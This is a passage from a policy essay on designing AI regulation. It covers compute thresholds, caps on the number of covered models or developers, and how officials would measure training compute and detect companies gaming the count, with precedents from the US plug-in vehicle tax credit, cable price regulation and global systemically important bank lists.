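Evaluators are also scarce. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist, but its framework would require every covered developer to hire an evaluator within six months of enactment. If fifty companies looked for evaluators at once, many would hire whoever was available. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. A rule that began with the largest developers would give qualified evaluators time to train more staff.

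This shortage is a reason to phase duties in, but the reason weakens as oversight capacity grows. Anthropic suggests government funding or a common industry fund for evaluators. If every covered developer paid into such a fund, the money for oversight would rise with the number of developers. A legislature that set a cap of 50 developers because its agency could handle 50 would have to revise the cap when the agency grew. Otherwise, the duties would end once the cap was exceeded, even if the agency had enough staff to enforce them.

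Sacks also warns that a new agency, which he calls a "DMV for AI" after the state offices that license drivers, would create long queues for testing and approval. Queues form only if developers need permission before release. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would publish its documents and could release its model without waiting for approval, and the agency could act afterwards against specific violations. If the agency fell behind, startups would be better off than in a queue, but safety would be worse because reports would go unread while the models were already in use.

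### Lighter duties for smaller developers

Tiered duties address the same problem without counting models. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, with duties that increase as a developer's revenue and spending grow, so a company that trains its first model above the threshold does not immediately need an annual audit. Because a company's tier depends on its own finances, its duties do not lapse when a competitor releases a fifty-first model, and no company can escape them by training extra models to raise the total.

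Tiers with fixed dollar figures still cover more companies as the industry grows. If a company earned $500 million last year and its revenue tripled in each of the next two years, its three-year total would be $6.5 billion. That exceeds the $5 billion condition for the Act's top tier, which the company would enter once it also met the spending condition. Tiers slow the growth in heavy duties but don't cap it. To firmly limit the regulator's work, a legislature would need to raise the tiers' dollar figures as well.

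Money is also a poor guide to danger, so tiers would track risk better if the heavier duties applied to models near the frontier and the lighter ones depended on what a model can do. One possible design would require independent evaluation and six-monthly risk reports for models within one order of magnitude of the largest training run, and safeguards, security and incident reporting for every model above 10^25 FLOP. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates for 2028, about 15 new models would fall in the upper tier and 33 in the lower one. Developers in the lower tier would report only incidents, so the regulator would routinely read reports on about 15 models a year.

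This design would answer most of Sacks's objection to a threshold far below the frontier, because a startup would not need an evaluator. The startup would still have to pay for security and safeguards. Legislators could add a revenue condition, but the rules would then miss some dangerous models. The developer that matches the 2027 model in December 2028 would remain in the lower tier, with a duty to guard its model. By about the start of 2032, on the same assumptions, matching that model would take less than 10^25 FLOP, and even the lower tier would not cover it. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense if the compute needed falls, but a regulator would then have to test models that no compute threshold had identified.

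## Counting developers and measuring the frontier in practice

A company can tell whether a fixed threshold applies to it from its own training compute alone. Under a coverage trigger, an official needs to know what every developer has trained, and under a relative threshold, what the leading developer has trained. Developers hold nearly all of that information. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's S.B. 53, describes a system in which companies disclose how they manage risks and government bodies check the disclosures. These checks can show whether a report is accurate, but they are much less likely to reveal a company that never reported, and missing one company can change the count.

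### Finding the training runs

Public records miss many large models. Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023, and its data leave out models that companies have never revealed.

An official can't work out the size of a company's training runs from the number of chips it has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2025, and that a laboratory with one million could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. Most research computing also goes to work other than training released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the runs behind released models took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, whose stock market filings disclose their spending, the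 shares were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

Cloud companies know more about individual customers. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that providers report twice a year how much compute each large customer used, based on allocation logs and billing records. They designed this for export controls, but an official could use the same reports to identify a company that had bought 5×10^26 FLOP and declared no model. Software can also distinguish training from other work on a provider's machines. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, however, nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when a customer splits training between providers.

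The best remedy is to make developers declare large training runs in advance. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate the total compute before the main training run begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines state that enforcement with fines starts on 2 August 2026. Reports from cloud providers could then reveal missing notices, except from companies that train on their own chips.

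### Adding up the compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* noted in 2024 that no standard method existed for measuring training compute, and argued that the details mattered little while the largest runs grew about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a first filter, since misclassifying a model only adds or removes some paperwork for its developer. But if a rule lapses when it covers too many developers, one misclassified model can end the duties for all of them.

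The European Commission now offers two methods. The first starts from the hardware:

> compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

The second starts from the model, and for some large language models it comes to:

> compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads. By this formula, training a model with 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3×10^23 FLOP.

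The hardware method's weak point is utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. In one of its worked examples, the Commission assumes 50 per cent utilisation for an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours. The total is 1.1×10^23 FLOP, just above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for the main training run on Nvidia's H800 chips. Even at 35 per cent, the image generator's total would be 7.6×10^22 FLOP, below the threshold.

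Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty because they know their parameters and token counts. An official could ask for both calculations and investigate any large gap between them. The Commission asks for one estimate, given to two significant figures, that is accurate to within 30 per cent in the provider's best judgement.

Outsiders estimate training compute far less accurately. When Epoch AI estimates it from test scores, the average error is a factor of 2.2 (90 per cent interval 1.1 to 5.0), and the method doesn't work for reasoning models. Epoch AI's 2025 list has 33 models, and it rates its estimates as high-precision for nine, low-precision for 14 and speculative for ten. The uncertain group is also large at the lower EU threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that threshold and another 126 that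 might be.

An auditor inside the company could check the figures against its computing logs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company record every job with its chip-hours, chip type, time window and owner. The company would convert different chips to a common unit and publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. Dean and Larsen think a company with strong reasons to cheat could do so too easily under this basic version, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

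Dean and Larsen want to verify a slowdown in AI development, so their summary shows how a company divides its compute between research, customers and other uses, but not the total for each model. Their log would link a research job to its code and datasets but would not have to name the model the job helped build. Legislators who wanted to use such logs to count developers would have to add a field for the model, and the auditor would have to convert chip-hours into operations.

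### Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training process rewards good answers. Much of the work is generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training. Denain and Wu put utilisation at 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. The same chip-hours could therefore imply compute totals that differ by a factor of four under the first range, or ten under the second.

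The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. But the Commission excludes failed experiments in generating synthetic data whose results the developer discards. A developer with many rejected samples therefore has some freedom to choose whether to count the compute that produced them. The Commission also excludes the compute used to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. It doesn't list the compute used to run that model as an exclusion, so the general rule would seem to include it.

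Distillation creates a larger gap, because the Commission leaves out the compute that trained the parent model. Before the guidelines appeared, the lawyer Zach Harned described in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* how a company might use this gap. The company could train a large model, never sell it in the EU, and use it to train a smaller one that is nearly as capable and stays below 10^25 FLOP.

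Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest allowing for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model in this way. A distilled model trained with 1.5×10^25 FLOP could then count as 1.5×10^26. This corrects part of the undercount, but the adjustment is itself an estimate, and a factor of ten is far too coarse for a rule that depends on whether the number of developers exceeds a cap.

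*Training Compute Thresholds* proposes avoiding these problems by counting only pre-training, the main run on a large body of general data. It reports that fine-tuning rarely takes more than about 14 per cent as much compute as pre-training. It also notes that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute, so a pre-training total may be a poor measure of what some of the most capable models can do.

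Legislators could use both measures. A developer would have duties if its total compute passed the threshold, but only models whose pre-training compute alone passed it would count towards the cap. Pre-training compute is easier to check because it depends mainly on the number of parameters and tokens. Some models would trigger duties without counting towards the cap, so the duties would stay in force longer.

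### Whose run it was

The company that trains a model may not be the one that sells it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that has a model built for it and markets it under its own name is the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. A website that only hosts someone else's model is not a provider. Rules like these would settle most cases in a count of developers.

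Ownership is harder to establish. An official applying Ball's 25 per cent test for affiliates would need to know shareholdings. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip exporters collect this information for high-risk customers, along with the names of parent companies, beneficial owners and directors. Commercial screening services can search for hidden links, but only in the records they have. Because a customer can also spread its work over several cloud providers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

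A foreign developer that puts a model on the EU market is subject to EU law and must normally appoint a representative in the EU. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU market and another company builds the model into a product sold there, that company becomes the provider, and it may not know how much compute the model took. Nobody has to report models that stay out of the EU altogether.

American officials would face the same limit. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the officials could follow foreign companies' records without agreements between governments, and as of July 2026 American export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud. Inspectors can also be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of a smuggling scheme that involved setting up dummy servers with copied serial numbers for inspection.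 A count limited to models on sale in the country would at least depend on companies that officials can question and fine.

### Which releases are new models

The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pre-training starts, including after release, as part of the same model. This can considerably reduce the number of models counted. Epoch AI's 2025 list has OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 as three models, although Epoch AI thinks o1 and o3 likely build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o, the three would count as one under the Commission's rule.

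The Commission regards a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original model is in the EU's upper tier, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 used fixed thresholds instead. It would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the extra training used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

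*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a model built from an open-weight one, shows how many steps a modification can involve. The developers first changed the model's expressed values, then continued its pre-training on privately held data and merged the resulting weights to protect its general abilities. They then ran two rounds of training on preferred answers and two of reinforcement learning. Each of the three main phases yields a model that the developers could use directly. Under the one-third rule, an official would add up the compute of all these steps and compare the total with that of the original run, without having to decide which step created a new model.

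A count of releases may miss models that a company keeps for itself. The Commission treats a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights. A model that only helps the company's own researchers would seem to fall outside that description, even if it were the largest in the world. Dean and Larsen's logs would help here because they record which model the company uses for each internal job. An auditor who saw heavy use of an unfamiliar model could ask how the company had trained it.

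### Publishing the count on a fixed date

Even an official who wants to publish on time needs a cut-off some weeks before publication. Under the EU's two-week notice period, a developer whose run crossed the compute threshold in late February could report it in mid-March, after a count published on 1 March. If the March count covered runs reported by 31 December, the official would have two months for questions and audits. Cloud reports that arrive twice a year would suit an annual or half-yearly count better than the monthly one in the illustrative clause.

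Estimates will also change after publication, so the clause should apply corrections only to the next count. Otherwise, a company could not be sure that its duties had ended. Publishing only a total would protect trade secrets, but nobody could challenge it. An official could instead publish the names of the counted models without their compute figures, so that developers could object if their models were wrongly included or left out. Telecommunications and tax officials have published counts with legal consequences, but of things that are easier to count than training runs.

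### A cap of 50 and eight models near the line

Suppose the duties end when more than 50 models exceed 10^26 FLOP. An official has firm evidence that 47 do. The best estimates for eight others are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Four of these estimates exceed the threshold, so the count is 51 and the duties end.

If the estimate for just one of those four is twice the true figure, the count is 50 and the duties should have continued. If all four are, the count is 47. If instead the four lower estimates are half the true figures, the count is 55. The width of this range depends on how well the official can measure compute.

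| Largest possible error in each estimate | Models in doubt | Possible count |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of two | 8 | 47 to 55 |
| 30 per cent, the EU's margin | 5 | 48 to 53 |
| 6 per cent, Dean and Larsen's figure for audited logs | 0 | 51 |

If the errors were independent and about as large as those in Epoch AI's test, there would be about a 36 per cent chance that the true count was 50 or lower and that the official was ending the duties too soon. Better auditing reduces that risk, and the EU's 30 per cent margin would not be enough on its own.

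Errors that all go in the same direction distort the count more. An official who assumed too high a utilisation for every company would overstate every figure based on hardware. Kumar and Manning's median projection is 47 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2027. Assuming models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each order of magnitude, the count would be about 36 if every figure were twice the true one, and about 68 if every figure were half of it. On the median projection, the first error is like reading the count about six months too early, and the second like reading it seven or eight months late. A change in the counting rules, such as leaving out reinforcement learning, could have a similar effect.

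A drafter can decide whether the clause should risk ending the duties too early or too late. The duties could end only if the count would exceed 50 even with every figure 30 per cent too high. In the example, only 48 models would still count, so the duties continue. This rule also gives companies that want the duties to end a reason to supply precise figures, since vague ones might not count.

### Ways to game the count

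Developers who want to reach the cap could release many small variants. The Commission's rule blocks the cheapest way to do this by treating a company's own variants, and those that others make on its behalf, as part of the original model. Independent companies could still add to the count by modifying a model with a third of its original compute. For a base model just above 10^26 FLOP, that would cost about $14 million in early 2028. Four such variants would cost about $57 million, compared with $170 million for four new training runs. The one-third rule is sensible for deciding who owes duties, but it makes the cap cheaper to reach. Counting only new pre-training runs toward the cap would remove this cheaper option.

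Companies can manipulate a count of developers by merging as well as by splitting. A company that can easily meet its duties might buy a small competitor to keep the count at 50, so that the duties stay in force for everyone else. Checks on shareholdings catch the simplest splits. If the official also used ownership as of the start of the previous year, a deal made just before the count would have no effect.

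Companies could understate or overstate their compute. A developer at 1.25×10^26 FLOP that wants to avoid duties could report 9.7×10^25 and stay within the 30 per cent margin. A developer at 8×10^25 that wants to help reach the cap could report 1.1×10^26, also within the margin, and would have duties for only about six months before the rules lapsed. Either report would breach the requirement to use best judgement, but an official would struggle to prove it. Audited logs are the best defence against both.

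Developers can also stay below the threshold legally. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, warn that developers might stop training at the threshold, leaving a model more prone to errors than if training had continued. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using a hundred to a thousand times more compute than usual when a model answers questions can cut training compute about a hundredfold. The EU also lets developers exclude compute spent generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible. Read literally, this exclusion would let a company publish its own synthetic data and leave out the compute used to generate it. Legislators could limit the exclusion to data published by someone else.

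The European Commission requires a developer to count the compute used to produce any existing weights it builds on, so a company cannot reset the count by handing a partly trained model to another company.

Developers could exploit any of these designs by delaying releases. One could hold back a model until the day after the cut-off, or several could release together to push a twelve-month count over the cap. Counting from the date of the advance notice would make both tactics less effective, because a company decides on a large training run long before it decides when to release the model. Fines for late notice would have to exceed what a company could gain from giving notice late.

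If the threshold is tied to the largest training run, the leading developer has a reason to hide a record run, and its rivals have a reason to exaggerate its size. Exaggerating costs nothing, unlike training a huge model to raise the threshold. Officials should therefore wait for an audited figure before moving the threshold, rather than rely on a press release.

### What each design requires an official to know

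Counting models requires the most information. The official must establish the compute, origin and release date of every model near the threshold, including models from companies that have never dealt with a regulator.

Counting developers takes less information about models than counting models does, because one training run well above the threshold is enough to include a company. On Epoch AI's 2025 list, eight of the twelve developers have a model estimated at twice the EU threshold or more. The other four are Inflection, Huawei, NVIDIA and Aramco. If every estimate were twice the true figure, the number of models above the threshold would fall from 33 to 24 and the number of developers from twelve to eight. The developer count is therefore at least as sensitive to error, in proportion, as the model count, because companies near the threshold often have only one or two models. But it gives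 officials fewer cases to investigate.

With a peg, the official only has to find the largest training run, and each developer compares its own compute with the published threshold. The newest model may not have the largest run. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. The largest run on the 2025 list is Grok 3's, at 4.6×10^26 FLOP, so a peg one order of magnitude below it would cover six of the 25 models with numerical estimates. If Grok 3 actually used half as much compute and the other estimates were correct, a correctly set threshold would cover 13 models, so the rule would miss seven. If Grok 3 used twice as much, a correctly set threshold would cover only two.

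A peg has one advantage in measurement. If a shared assumption doubles every company's compute figure, the threshold doubles too, so the rule still covers the same models. Under a fixed threshold with a cap, the same assumption could change which models are covered.

| Design | What the official needs | Who holds it | Effect of a figure twice the true one on Epoch AI's list | Easiest way to game it |
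|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of models | Compute, origin and date of every model near the line | All developers, and cloud providers in part | 24 models instead of 33, if every figure is wrong | Variants from independent companies |
| Count of developers | One model clearly above the line per company, and who owns whom | Developers and company registries | 8 developers instead of 12, if every figure is wrong | Spin-offs and acquisitions |
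| Peg to the largest run | Compute of the largest run | The leading developer | 7 of 13 models missed, if only the largest run's figure is wrong | Hiding or exaggerating the record |

An audit of the few companies able to train the largest model would supply most of the information needed to peg a threshold to that model's compute. Under either method of counting developers, the hardest cases are companies near the threshold, which are often smaller and less used to audits. An auditor would have to examine each of them before the official could say whether the number of developers had passed the cap.

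## How count limits and moving thresholds have worked in other laws

Regulators in other fields have used count limits and moving thresholds for decades. Some of these rules relied on facts that companies could report and officials could check, such as the number of cars sold, while others relied on estimates, and officials argued over whose to use.

### A tax credit that ended after 200,000 cars

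Until September 2025, Americans who bought plug-in electric cars could claim a federal tax credit. For most of its history the credit was worth $2,500 to $7,500, depending on the size of the battery, and Congress limited how many of each manufacturer's cars could qualify. Under the U.S. Code's *New qualified plug-in electric drive motor vehicles* (2020), a phase-out began in the second calendar quarter after the one in which a manufacturer's U.S. sales of these cars since the end of 2009 reached 200,000. Buyers then received half the credit for two quarters, 25 per cent of it for two more, and nothing after that.

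When Congress created the plug-in electric vehicle credit in October 2008, it set one limit for the whole industry. The phase-out was to begin after 250,000 qualifying vehicles had been sold in the United States, according to the Alternative Fuels Data Center's *Energy Improvement and Extension Act of 2008*. Less than five months later, Congress replaced that limit with one of 200,000 vehicles per manufacturer. An older credit for hybrid cars already had a limit per manufacturer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Plug-In Electric Vehicle Tax Credit* (2019). That limit was 60,000 hybrids, which Toyota reached in the second quarter of 2006 and Honda in the third quarter of 2007.

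The illustrative AI clause, which ends everyone's duties after the fifty-first model, resembles the industry-wide limit that Congress dropped. Under that limit, one company's customers could have lost the credit because a competitor sold more cars. A limit per manufacturer let each company forecast its phase-out from its own sales.

Manufacturers counted their own sales and reported them each quarter to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Tesla's reports showed that it made its 200,000th sale in the third quarter of 2018, according to the IRS's *Phase-out of Credit for New Qualified Plug-in Electric Drive Motor Vehicles* (2018). General Motors passed the limit one quarter later, so each reduction in the credit for its vehicles came three months after Tesla's.

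| Manufacturer | Quarter of the 200,000th sale | $7,500 until | $3,750 until | $1,875 until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | July to September 2018 | 31 December 2018 | 30 June 2019 | 31 December 2019 |
| General Motors | October to December 2018 | 31 March 2019 | 30 September 2019 | 31 March 2020 |

Tesla confirmed that it delivered its 200,000th American car in July 2018, days into a new quarter. Fortune's *Tesla Buyers Hear Clock Ticking as $7,500 Credit Phases Out* (2018) reports that the analyst Gene Munster speculated that the delay was deliberate, because Tesla had sent more cars to Canada and had many in transit at the end of June. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, denied any intentional slowdown. Whatever the cause, the delay helped buyers, because a June sale would have started each step of the phase-out three months earlier. Customers eligible for the full credit would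 have received $3,750 less per car in the last quarter of 2018, and $1,875 less in the second and fourth quarters of 2019.

The IRS had to decide what counted as a sale. Its *30D manufacturer FAQs* tell manufacturers to report a car when its title first passes to someone under state law. A dealer's loaner car therefore counts at once in a state that makes the dealer take title to it, and elsewhere only when a customer buys it. Companies under common control, generally meaning more than 50 per cent of the votes, share one limit, so a carmaker could not get a second 200,000 credits by setting up a subsidiary. The count was easy to check because each sale leaves a title record outside the company. Fine-tuned models have no such record, and counting them requires deciding whether each is a new model, a question that does not arise with cars.

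The statute fixed the phase-out dates once the 200,000th sale occurred, without any official decision, and the IRS only announced them. The IRS's *Plug-in electric vehicle manufacturer crosses 200,000 sold threshold* (2019) announced General Motors' phase-out on 26 March 2019, six days before the first reduction. In an AI law, a delay that started at the fifty-first release could leave developers with equally little notice. Starting the delay at the official count, as in the illustrative clause, would avoid this.

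The dispute that followed was over the size of the limit. In 2019 one bill would have abolished it, and another would have let each manufacturer sell 400,000 more cars with a credit of up to $7,000. The Congressional Research Service noted that both would help the domestic manufacturers whose credits had begun to shrink. A third would have repealed the credit altogether. By 2022 Toyota was in its phase-out and observers expected Nissan and Ford to follow, according to Fox Business' *The Inflation Reduction Act is changing electric car tax credits*. The heads of General Motors, Ford, Toyota's North American business and Stellantis had all pressed Congress about the limit, according to Thomson Reuters' *Guidance, list of eligible cars issued for revised electric vehicle credits*.

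Congress removed the limit in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 for vehicles sold after that year, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. By the end of 2022, Tesla's customers had gone three years without a credit, and General Motors' customers two years and nine months. A 2025 law ended the credit itself for vehicles acquired after 30 September 2025, according to the IRS.

Companies wanted this limit lifted because reaching it meant losing a benefit. If an AI law had a coverage trigger, reaching the cap would free companies from duties, so they would have good reason to defend the cap and no reason to ask Congress to raise it.

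### Cable prices and the burden of proof

The 1992 Cable Act let the local authorities that grant cable franchises, usually cities or counties, regulate the price of basic cable television only where the cable system did not face "effective competition". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides whether each franchise area has effective competition, and price regulation ends in those that do. This is the closest American precedent for a lapse.

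The statute defines effective competition with four tests, which the Federal Register (2015) sets out:

| Test | What must be true in the franchise area |
|---|---|
| Low penetration | Fewer than 30 per cent of households subscribe to the cable system |
| Competing provider | At least two unaffiliated providers each offer comparable programming to at least 50 per cent of households, and more than 15 per cent of households subscribe to providers other than the largest |
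| Municipal provider | The franchising authority runs its own video service and offers it to at least 50 per cent of households |
| Telephone company | A local telephone company or its affiliate offers comparable video service, other than by satellite |

In 1993, cable companies had about 95 per cent of pay-television subscribers, and few franchise areas passed any of the tests for effective competition. The FCC therefore presumed that no cable system faced effective competition, and an operator had to prove otherwise. To do so, it had to buy a list of the franchise area's zip codes and figures on its rivals' subscribers, prepare a legal filing and pay a fee. The American Cable Association, which represents small operators, told the FCC that many of its members faced obvious competition but did not apply because of these costs.

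By the end of 2013, satellite companies had 34.2 million subscribers and telephone companies had 11.3 million. Together they served about 34 per cent of the country's 133.8 million households, more than double the statute's 15 per cent threshold. The FCC reversed its presumption in June 2015, although Congress had not changed any of the statute's percentages. A local authority that wanted to regulate prices now had to prove that the competing-provider test was not met, and the FCC ended existing permissions unless authorities refiled with evidence.

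The FCC had good national evidence but little local evidence. Since the start of 2013 it had found effective competition in 1,433 of the 1,440 communities it examined. But operators chose which cases to bring, and critics objected that operators would not pay to file where they expected to lose. The FCC replied that satellite service was available nearly everywhere, so the unexamined communities were probably similar. That inference is reasonable for the typical community but cannot identify the exceptions. The FCC also cited figures for 210 television markets, whose boundaries do not match those of franchise areas.

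Local authorities and broadcasters sued, arguing that the statute required a finding for each area. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order in *National Association of Telecommunications Officers and Advisors v. Federal Communications Commission* (Ginsburg, 2017). Judge Ginsburg reasoned that the FCC had strong evidence about most areas and had given every authority a chance to rebut the presumption. Authorities also had a "powerful incentive" to do so, because they wanted to keep their power over prices. The court deferred to the FCC's reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine of deference in 2024, so an agency that tried the same thing today would have a harder case.

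The incentive was weaker than the court assumed. The FCC told Senator Al Franken in a letter that, even before the change, fewer than one-fifth of the communities entitled to regulate prices had taken the steps to do so. The first authority to challenge the new presumption, the Campbell County Cable Board in Kentucky, lost, according to Next TV's *FCC Denies First Challenge to Cable Competition Presumption*. The Massachusetts Department of Telecommunications and Cable had more success, filing petitions for a number of communities, some of which regained the power to regulate, according to its *Cable Television Rate Regulation*.

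Those communities then lost rate regulation through a different test. In 2018 the cable company Charter argued that DirecTV Now, a streaming service owned by the telephone company AT&T, counted as competition under the telephone-company test. The FCC agreed, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in *Massachusetts Department of Telecommunications & Cable v. Federal Communications Commission* (2020). Next TV described the areas at issue, in Massachusetts and Hawaii, as essentially the last places in the country with regulated cable prices. The telephone-company test has no minimum number of subscribers, so a service available to anyone with a broadband connection could satisfy it everywhere at once. Its drafters had in mind telephone companies that built video networks, but its wording also covered streaming.

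The burden of proof in a coverage trigger can matter as much as the cap. Suppose the cap is 50 models and an official cannot tell whether the count has passed it. If the duties stayed in force until developers proved that the count exceeded 50, developers would need figures on their competitors' compute, much as small cable operators needed figures on their rivals' subscribers. They would probably fail to prove it, and the duties would continue. If the duties instead ended unless the official proved that the count was 50 or lower, the same gaps in the evidence would end them, and developers would have a reason to withhold their figures.

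A mistake about cable competition did less damage than miscounting AI models would, because the FCC made a separate finding for each area. If it wrongly presumed competition in one town, only that town lost its price regulation.

### The dispute over 70 per cent in 2007

Another provision of cable law gives the regulator more power once cable becomes widespread. Congress wrote it in 1984 in case cable came to dominate television. Once cable systems with at least 36 channels are available to 70 per cent of American households, and 70 per cent of those households subscribe, the FCC may write any further rules it needs to "provide diversity of information sources". Lawyers call this the 70/70 test.

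In November 2007 Kevin Martin, the FCC's chairman, told reporters that "just over 70%" of the households that could get cable subscribed to it, according to Cablefax's *Martin's Math*. Nobody disputed that cable was available to at least 70% of households. The commissioners were about to vote on the annual report on competition in video services, which would have made the subscription finding official. Martin was reportedly planning to use the finding to regulate the cable industry more heavily.

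Two of the five commissioners' statements attached to the FCC's *Thirteenth Annual Report* (2009) show how little agreement there was about the data. One commissioner listed the estimates that the FCC had cited for 2005, which differed by almost 15 percentage points:

| Source of the 2005 estimate | Share of homes with access to cable that subscribed |
|---|---|
| Kagan, a research firm | 53.1 per cent |
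| FCC's Form 325, a questionnaire for cable systems | 54 per cent |
| FCC's survey of cable prices | 56.3 per cent |
| Nielsen, the audience-measurement company | 63.3 per cent |
| Warren Communications News, a trade publisher | 67.8 per cent |

All five were below 70 per cent. Martin's new figure came from Warren, which had given the highest estimate in 2005. The same commissioner pointed out that the established cable companies were losing video subscribers, which makes a rise past 70 per cent harder to explain.

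Martin had a reasonable argument for using Warren's figures. According to E-Commerce Times, he said Warren was the only research company that surveyed every cable system directly at least once a year, whereas the FCC's own surveys took samples. But Warren did not claim that its figures were reliable enough for this purpose. Its publisher, Paul Warren, told Cablefax that the numbers depended on what cable systems chose to report, and that the company had none for systems that did not take part. The managing editor of its directory said it could have added "two dozen footnotes".

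The commissioners also argued over which figures they had seen. One complained in a statement that the draft relied solely on Warren and left out the FCC's own survey results, which every earlier report had included. Martin replied that nobody had asked for those results until the day before the meeting, Cablefax's *Cable360AM* reported. Robert McDowell, a Republican like Martin, had already objected to the "plucking of one study" to support what might be a predetermined outcome. He noted that a year earlier the FCC had put the share at about 60 per cent, according to Cablefax's *Not on Board*.

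The meeting on 27 November began twelve hours late, according to *November FCC Meeting* by the lawyer Horvitz (2007). The commissioners approved the report without concluding that cable had passed the test, and they ordered cable operators to supply their subscriber data within 60 days of the report's publication in the Federal Register, according to Advanced Television's *FCC cable regulation stumbles* (2007). The head of the American Cable Association objected that many small systems, most with only a few hundred subscribers, would find it difficult or impossible to produce figures for 2006, Cablefax (2007) reported. The FCC did not release the report until 16 January 2009, almost fourteen months after the vote.

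The provision sets a precise percentage but has no rule about whose data to use. Martin wanted the power that came with passing 70 per cent and chose the one source that put cable above it. He was stopped because he needed the votes of other commissioners. The illustrative AI clause also leaves the source unspecified, and its safeguard is weaker because a single Secretary publishes the number of models. A Secretary who wanted the duties to end could count every model with a speculative compute estimate, and one who wanted them to continue could count only models whose developers had confirmed the figure. The two counts would differ greatly because most public estimates are so uncertain. A drafter could prevent this by naming the source and the counting method in the statute.

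### Banks that count as a share of the total

The international rules for the largest banks use a moving threshold that has worked smoothly for over a decade. Since 2011 the Financial Stability Board, a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, has published a list of global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world's financial system. National authorities make these banks hold more capital and prepare for an orderly wind-down. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, designed the scoring method for the list.

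The method measures each bank on 13 indicators, such as its total exposures, its cross-border lending and the payments it handles. Each indicator score is the bank's share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks, in hundredths of a percentage point:

> indicator score = 10,000 × (the bank's amount ÷ the total for all banks in the sample)

The indicators fall into five equally weighted categories, one of which is capped, and a bank's overall score is the average of its category scores. A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list, so the threshold is roughly 1.3 per cent of the sample's total. Banks with higher scores go into higher "buckets" with larger capital requirements. Supervisors can also use their own judgement to add a bank to the list.

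The list of global systemically important banks has had between 28 and 30 banks every year since it began, and 29 in each of the three years to 2025, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024) and Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB publishes 2025 G-SIB list* (2025). The Financial Stability Board's *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025) shows that no bank joined or left that year, although two moved to a higher bucket and one to a lower one. In an earlier revision, the Board removed the French group BPCE and reduced the requirements for BNP Paribas and Credit Suisse, according to GlobalCapital's *European banks move down G-SIB ranks*.

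The formula keeps the list short. If every bank doubled in size, every score would stay the same. The scores of all the banks in the sample cannot add up to more than 10,000, so at most 76 banks could reach 130, however large the industry became. A threshold expressed as a share of a total therefore limits how many banks it covers without anyone having to count them.

Banks have complained that a score calculated this way depends on what their rivals do. Suppose a bank has €2 trillion of a sample total of €160 trillion on every indicator. It scores 125 and is not on the list. If all the other banks shrink by 5 per cent, the total falls to about €152 trillion and the bank's score rises to about 131. The bank then joins the list and needs more capital, although its own business has not changed. A bank that shrinks to get off the list can remain on it if its competitors shrink too.

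The Federal Reserve responded to this complaint by adding a second score for American banks, which divides by fixed amounts instead of current totals. That score depends only on a bank's own figures, but banks then complained that ordinary economic growth was pushing it up. Compute thresholds have the same two problems, since general growth in compute use pushes more developers over a fixed threshold, while a threshold pegged to a competitor's training run depends on figures a developer doesn't control.

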